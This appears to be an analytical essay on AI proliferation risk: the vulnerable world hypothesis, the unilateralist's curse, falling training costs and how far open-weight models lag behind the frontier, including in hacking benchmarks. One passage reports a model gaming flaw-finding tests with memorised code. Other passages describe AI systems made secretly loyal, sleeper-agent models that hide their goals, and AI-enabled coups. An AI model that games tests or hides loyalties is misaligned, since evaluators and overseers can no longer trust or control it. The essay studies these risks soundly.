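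If the joke were literally true, N would grow much faster than the steady drop of one point suggests. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so about one person in 32,000 scores above 160, but about one in 740 scores above 145. The minimum would take 22.5 years to fall from 160 to 145, and the number of people able to destroy the world would increase more than fortyfold. But nobody has measured such a minimum. Yudkowsky has pointed out that even if the law were exactly true, no one could use it to predict a date, because no one knows the current minimum.

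### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked on the race model, treated the danger more carefully in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent something.

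His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics, but students would work out the method, someone who opposed the ban would publish it, and scientists abroad would discover it themselves. Among the many people able to make a bomb, some would use one out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happened.

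Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

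Of the four kinds of vulnerability Bostrom describes, having fewer builders would help most with "easy nukes", where too many people can cause mass destruction. How many is too many depends on the damage each can do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but even one such group would be too many if it could make a disease that killed billions. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored suppliers might sell made-to-order DNA, rather than letting anyone buy the machine that makes it.

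Having fewer groups able to build AI would help less where powerful states have reasons to act destructively, since two states are enough to create that danger. For example, they would have such a reason if whichever side launched its nuclear missiles first could win a war unharmed. It would also not necessarily help where a great many people each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases, since a few companies could still serve millions of customers.

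The remaining kind is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned the people of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Very few people could build such a bomb, and those who did had considerable expertise, but they still made the error.

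### Hanson's doubts

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post on an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that many people in technology believed it was becoming easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, germs, bombs or computer hacking, but that he had yet to see anyone present data over time showing this trend.

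Hanson added a comment by Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, who had studied measures of weapons' lethality. Sandberg found that the deadliness of weapons rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

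Hanson also objected to making policy from extreme cases, since lawyers warn that bad cases make bad law. Bostrom's remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and Hanson thought Bostrom had neglected how these could go wrong. A world government powerful enough to stop every lone attacker might be very hard to remove if it became a tyranny.

The lack of a trend is good evidence that Yudkowsky's law does not describe the past, but weaker evidence about the future, because one discovery could matter more than centuries of gradual change. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with air made of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that spread across the planet. Nielsen argues that people seldom find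 dangerous techniques by chance, and instead use their understanding to search for them.

AI could make such searches easier, which is the main reason to think Hanson's data may be a poor guide. The low-skilled man who breached 14 companies with AI agents is a small example of the trend Hanson had not seen. But one case doesn't establish a trend, and breaching companies is far less harmful than devastating a civilisation.

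### When well-meaning people act alone

Having more AI developers can be more dangerous even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action without the others' consent. If the action is harmful, most of them may judge it correctly and do nothing, but one person who overestimates its benefits is enough for it to happen. The more people there are, the more likely it is that someone will make that mistake.

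If each person has a 5% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one acts is 23% for five people and 92% for fifty. This is the same formula as for independent catastrophes, except that p is the chance of an honest mistake.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, saying that they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

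Releasing the weights of an AI model fits this pattern well. Any developer with a model can publish it without asking the others, and nobody can recall the copies. If fifty companies have similar models and forty-nine decide that the weights are too dangerous to publish, the remaining company still determines whether such a model is released.

Competence helps here, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the 2016 model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action good. With four people, the chance that someone acts is about 50%. If better judgement halved the size of the errors, that chance would fall to about 9%. But with fifty people this competent, it would rise to 68%.

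Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act. They can share their evidence, or set a minimum benefit for acting that rises with the number of others who could act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also proposes, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", that people defer to laws and customs that prevent them from acting alone.

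Critics have questioned how far the curse extends. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it does not affect every group of agents, because people who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support conformity. Many valuable things began with someone most others thought was wrong. The calculation also assumes that people's errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they may all be right or all be wrong.

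The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can block an action, a single overly cautious person can stop a good one. If five regulators all had to approve each model, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block 23% of the models that deserved approval.

### The danger of too few builders

Almost every remedy for having too many actors gives a few of them authority over everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how such concentrated power could lead to a coup. At present, even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could replace them, a very small group might seize a country with little human support.

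The researchers identify three ways in which advanced AI would make this easier. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. For example, an army rushing to match a rival might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them controlled weapons. Third, a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and hack into military equipment.

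Competence does not protect against a developer misusing its own AI, and may make the danger worse. A developer that can make an AI system do exactly what it intends can make the system loyal to its chief executive. Government inspectors may be unable to detect that loyalty if the developer's technical skill is far ahead of theirs.

Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if a single project leads the field, but still serious if several are about equally strong. It advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It also wants developers to share their capabilities with several independent groups, let outsiders audit their models for hidden loyalties, and keep security strict enough to restrain their own executives. Forethought also says that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.

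This reasoning concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and much of it is a forecast. It has some experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *AI-enabled coups*, adds that a human coup could open the way for AI systems with goals of their own, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them and would have few people left to restrain it.

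The advice to avoid centralisation conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that teams should merge. But in their model, the danger of a race depends as much on enmity between teams as on how many teams there are, so several developers that trusted one another and shared safety research could get much of the benefit of a merger while still being able to check one another's power.

### The case for giving everyone access

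Supporters of open-weight models want to spread the power much further. A company or government cannot keep a model's capabilities to itself if anyone can download the model, and it cannot later withdraw access from people it dislikes. Outsiders can examine the weights for faults and hidden loyalties. If a few people use a model to attack others, many more can use the same model to defend themselves.

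Open weights are a serious answer to the danger of exclusive access, but weights are only part of what makes a developer powerful. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A citizen with the same weights and one computer could run very few. Open weights also don't stop a company from publishing one model and keeping a better one for itself, and inspecting the weights would not reliably reveal whether a model is secretly loyal to someone.

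Openness can also be partial. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that some information should spread as widely as possible, such as fixes for faults and perhaps ways to make models use less energy, but that simple tricks that unlock unexpected abilities should not. A developer could likewise give outside auditors full access to a model without publishing it.

The argument about defenders is strongest for software, where the owner of a program can use a model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. It is much weaker for diseases and nuclear weapons, because there may be no good defence against them and the one person in a million who wants to use them would need to succeed only once.

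## How quickly does it get cheaper to train a given AI model?

The cost of training an AI model to a given standard has been falling for years, so more people can afford it. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. Meanwhile, the most advanced models became far more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to explain how both trends can happen at once.

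### Cheaper chips and better methods

In this model, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. Those operations produce a performance of p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the training method. Performance as a function of investment is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)). Chips and training methods both improve over time, so the same investment gives higher performance each year.

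Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how often a model classifies a picture correctly. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as fixing software. Performance usually improves smoothly, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

Chips used for machine learning doubled in price performance about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods halved the compute needed for the ImageNet task about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is close to the 3.8 a year implied by the fall from $1,000 to $5.

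### Who gets a new capability first

As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine a very large AI company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one. Later the smaller company can too, but by then the large one can train models well beyond X. Eventually the individual can also afford to train a model with X.

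If a capability is dangerous, such as the ability to break into computers, the developers that spend the most on training should encounter it first. They have some time to warn others and use their better models to build defences before it spreads, although defences are harder to build in biology than in software.

The companies with the most compute will not necessarily be the first to discover a dangerous capability. They may train a model that has one and fail to notice it. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised group with a modest budget could be the first to build a dangerous model that needs similarly little compute.

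The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, which is increasingly untrue. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in detail in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Other developers have to rediscover unpublished methods, hire people who know them or wait for a leak. This delays the access effect for anyone training a model rather than downloading a finished one.

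### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure improvements in method, researchers need to compare models trained years apart. This is difficult because new models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, while older models get nearly everything wrong on the newer tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Many of the models had scores on several of the same tests, so the researchers could place every model and test on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%.

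They then related capability to training compute with the equation C = k log F + b, where C is the model's capability, F is the FLOP used to train it, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the four models in each generation differed in compute but not in method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

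The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is based on only twelve models. The two older Llama generations imply improvements of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result the researchers distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold. Earlier work had found that better methods halved the compute needed about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year.

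### What a $100 million training run would cost later

Small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal after a few years. Suppose the compute for a training run costs $100 million today, and the price of compute stays the same. The cost of matching the resulting model would fall as follows:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
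| Threefold | $33 million | $3.7 million | $412,000 |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $463,000 | $13,000 |
| Ninefold | $11 million | $137,000 | $1,700 |

If the cost of training falls sixfold a year, a well-funded start-up could afford a run in three years that only a large company can afford today, and a hobbyist could afford it in five. If the cost falls threefold a year, the hobbyist would have to wait about three years longer. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, fiftyfold a year, the run would cost 32 cents after five years, which is too implausible for the top of the range to be taken literally.

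The table doesn't account for chips getting cheaper. If the price performance of chips kept doubling every two years, the $13,000 would fall to about $2,300. But chips can become more expensive to buy or rent when demand grows faster than supply.

It also leaves out most of what a developer pays for besides the final training run. Developers have to collect and filter data and make many trial runs, some of which fail. They also need people who know how to set up the training, whose salaries do not fall sixfold a year.

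The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware, gives some idea of how much labour it takes to improve training methods. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement would represent nearly $900,000 of labour, though METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. Newcomers can copy the published result for free, but they would have to repeat some of the work to get a large company's secret methods.

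### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

The speedrun became about 33 times faster in roughly two years, or five to six times faster each year. This agrees well with Ho and colleagues' estimate, but the volunteers were tuning one small model for one task, and some of their tricks may not work elsewhere.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress at a small scale. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using the published methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these made training about 44 times more efficient over six years, so efficiency slightly less than doubled each year. At that rate, a $100 million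 run would still cost over $4 million after five years.

The experiment covered only pre-training, so it missed gains from later stages. Part of the difference may also come from scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends and employs several of Ho's co-authors, has pointed out that some advances help only in large training runs. A method that cuts a company's compute use by 90% may save a hobbyist almost nothing. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. If their assumption is wrong, a rate estimated from the largest models will overstate how quickly small developers can build their own.

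Patel and Han used datasets that anyone could download. But if the best new data stays inside a few companies, outsiders will miss much of the improvement, even if they know every detail of the model's design.

Epoch AI also argues that efficiency can raise spending. When each dollar of compute produces a better model, buying compute becomes more worthwhile, and a company may use a sixfold saving to train a far more capable model for the same money or more. So the cost of a given capability can fall sharply while the largest budgets keep growing.

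### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that seem to show much faster progress among the most advanced models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

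Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

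This does not mean that training has become seven times cheaper, because a company can lower its loss by spending more as well as by improving its methods, and OpenAI did not say how much compute each model used. It attributed the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating its research.

The change may also be a one-off. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then got the gains from two years of delayed work all at once. This fits Zvi Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, part of the sudden fall in 2026 is progress that would otherwise have appeared earlier.

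Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes a model useful. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of OpenAI's models with an index of their capabilities. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. The gains came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. This is another reason why the price of pre-training is a poor guide to what a small developer can achieve, since the developer may be able to start from someone else's model and improve it.

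### Do the biggest spenders stay ahead?

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep a lead in performance even as older capabilities spread, because every gain in efficiency helps these investors too. They make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs already did this with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more can improve performance very little, and others have had plenty of time to catch up.

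*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that something similar will happen much more widely. Its "meek" models are models trained on small budgets. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026), describes the paper's main comparison. Two developers each start with $1,000 for training. One spends the same amount every year, while the other's budget grows 3.6-fold each year. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but its lead later shrinks even though its budget keeps growing.

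The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) removes 30% of a model's avoidable error, and better chips and methods quadruple everyone's effective compute each year. The gap between the two models then peaks after a little over three years, at about 24% of the avoidable error they started with. It falls to 10% after ten years and about 1% after twenty. By then the richer developer has vastly more compute, but its model has hardly any avoidable error left to remove.

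On these numbers, the richer developer would be spending about $134 trillion on one training run after twenty years, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Its budget would have to stop growing well before then, which would help the poorer developer catch up sooner.

Pilz and colleagues accept that strongly diminishing returns would erode the leaders' advantage, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a small difference in loss, a measure of a model's error, can still matter a great deal. OpenAI thinks it can, because smaller reductions in loss should bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the lowest loss possible. GPT-4 and the model that began to make mathematical breakthroughs differed in loss by only about 0.15. If OpenAI is right, two models could be almost equal by the measure Gundlach and colleagues use and still differ enormously in what they can do.

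The answer also depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends the meek models analysis, points out that scores on an ordinary test must eventually converge because nobody can get more than 100%. In a contest, however, a small advantage may decide the outcome. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a small advantage might also decide whether a hacker or the people defending a network succeed. The MIT researchers acknowledge this exception and say their predictions may also fail if models learn from data that other AI systems generate, or go beyond imitating people.

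So far, the evidence of convergence is thin. The MIT researchers found that commercial models with fixed running costs were rapidly becoming more alike, but they called the data sparse. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a rival can come near OpenAI, but Microsoft is not a low-budget developer.

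Whether small developers ever catch up with the leaders matters less for misuse, because someone who wants to use capability X to attack a hospital only needs a model that can do X. The leaders' advantage matters more for defence, since a hospital protected by a much better model than the attacker's may be safe from X when one protected by a similar model is not.

### Forecasts for the next few years

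In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could be training frontier models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that better methods could make this equivalent to a million times as much. He also expected the cost of reaching any given capability to fall about a thousandfold in five years. A few companies would therefore dominate the frontier, while older capabilities spread quickly.

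Nearly three years later, Scharre's cost projection looks reasonable and perhaps cautious. He projected a thousandfold fall in five years, or about fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year from better methods alone. Compute has grown less dramatically, at least at Anthropic. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, less than ten times the 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 was the first to exceed. Scharre's deadline is still years away and other companies may have trained larger models, but capabilities have clearly advanced a long way without a thousandfold increase in compute.

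Another forecast, made by researchers in 2022, was that developers could use up the available high-quality text by 2026 if their training datasets kept growing at the same rate. It is now 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster than before.

Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and calculated that the best models would then manage tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this forecast naive and noted that a similar straight line drawn in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models.

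### Why the trend cannot run for decades

The sixfold annual rate cannot continue for twenty years. If it did, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink to about 27 billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. A large language model needs more than that to produce a single word. Learning a difficult skill must take some minimum amount of computing, and although nobody knows what that minimum is, progress has to slow down before reaching it.

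Hardware also has limits, since transistors cannot become smaller than atoms. Pilz and colleagues note that some of the recent gains came from chips that do arithmetic with less precise numbers, which raised price performance by up to ten times. Going from 32 binary digits to 16, and then to 8, saves a great deal, but chip designers cannot repeat this for long because a number needs at least one digit.

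Economic limits may come sooner. Much of the progress in methods depends on expensive experiments, which companies fund because they expect better models to earn more money. If investors lose patience, or if electricity and chips become scarce, growth in the largest training runs and the search for better methods could slow. Costs would then fall more slowly for everyone else, since small developers rely heavily on discoveries that large ones pay for.

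AI could also speed up progress beyond what past trends suggest. OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and that a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. But in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best of six AI models, with a budget of up to $10,000, improved on an already highly tuned record by only about 1.5%.

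## How soon do the strongest capabilities reach anyone with a computer?

Falling training costs take years to bring a model within a hobbyist's budget, but publishing a model's weights removes most of the cost in a day. The developer has already paid for the chips, data, specialists and failed experiments, so everyone else pays only to run the model. The lag between an ability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight one therefore helps predict when that ability will become widely available.

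### What it takes to run a downloaded model

The largest open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to about half a byte each, the weights take up roughly 1.5 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card from 2025 holds 32 gigabytes, so a user would need nearly fifty cards just to store them.

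Most people who want to use such a model rent access instead. Hosting companies load the weights onto their own machines and charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Customers turned away by one host can try another, or rent computers and load the weights themselves. Moonshot's licence requires some large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* notes that this does not apply to people who run the model only for themselves.

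### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time between the two dates averaged four months.

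That figure relies on a lenient standard for when an open-weight model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

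The lag also changes from day to day. Using a different index, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch.

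These figures measure only past delays. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, but the best closed model on 3 December scored 368. The 93-day lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to reach 368.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, according to the news site Signal and Syntax. That is twice Epoch's average for roughly the same period, so the measured lag depends on the choice of tests.

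Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, and say that open-weight models have caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous one. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's first reasoning model, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, it took 4.8 months to match one early model and six to match another. Both times are shorter than in the second era, but neither is half as long, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. Epoch's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly.

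### Britain's tests of hacking ability

An average over many subjects may be a poor guide to a dangerous one, so the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking alone. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

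The researchers first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Of these, 18 suited people with technical training but little experience of security, 25 suited those with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

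The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The main simulation, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was released.

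Together, these results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models that AISI tested from January to September 2025. The network results are weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because they come from only a few simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the tests are a better measure of the lag than of the danger to a well-protected company.

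The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

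### A wide gap in writing exploits

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar estimate. It placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. GPT-5.2 is a closed model six months older than GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6 is four months older. Like Ho and colleagues, CAISI puts models and tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model of ability θ (theta) completes a task of difficulty δ (delta) with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

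However, closed models had improved sharply since Opus 4.6. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. AISI warned that the four-to-seven-month lag it had found did not predict when open-weight models would make the same jump.

The British and American institutes looked for that jump in Kimi K3. They ran two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer, and scores points for each stage it reaches. The last stage lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The results below come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), with some of the ExploitBench figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails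 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but it scored zero on the most dangerous part of ExploitBench. A general index could not have revealed this gap, because a model can make up for weak hacking with strong mathematics or programming. The evaluation was preliminary and used few tests, but a difference of 20 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance.

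Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, whereas the best closed models completed it six or seven times. A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, though, the first few failures might alert the defenders.

### GLM-5.3 narrows the gap

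Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers, Fasano and colleagues, found that it could build complete exploits without human help, which Kimi K3 could not do. In their ExploitBench tests, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). By this measure, open-weight models matched the April jump in about four months.

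A smaller version of the model combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, it scored 160, while GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. Barry puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in this area (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had reached 171 by October, but warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests.

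The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attacks modelled on real incidents. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that in a separate test of flaw-finding, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what a tester has changed, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw in a program it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily distort estimates of how far open models lag behind them.

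### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 91.4% on a public set of difficult science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose.

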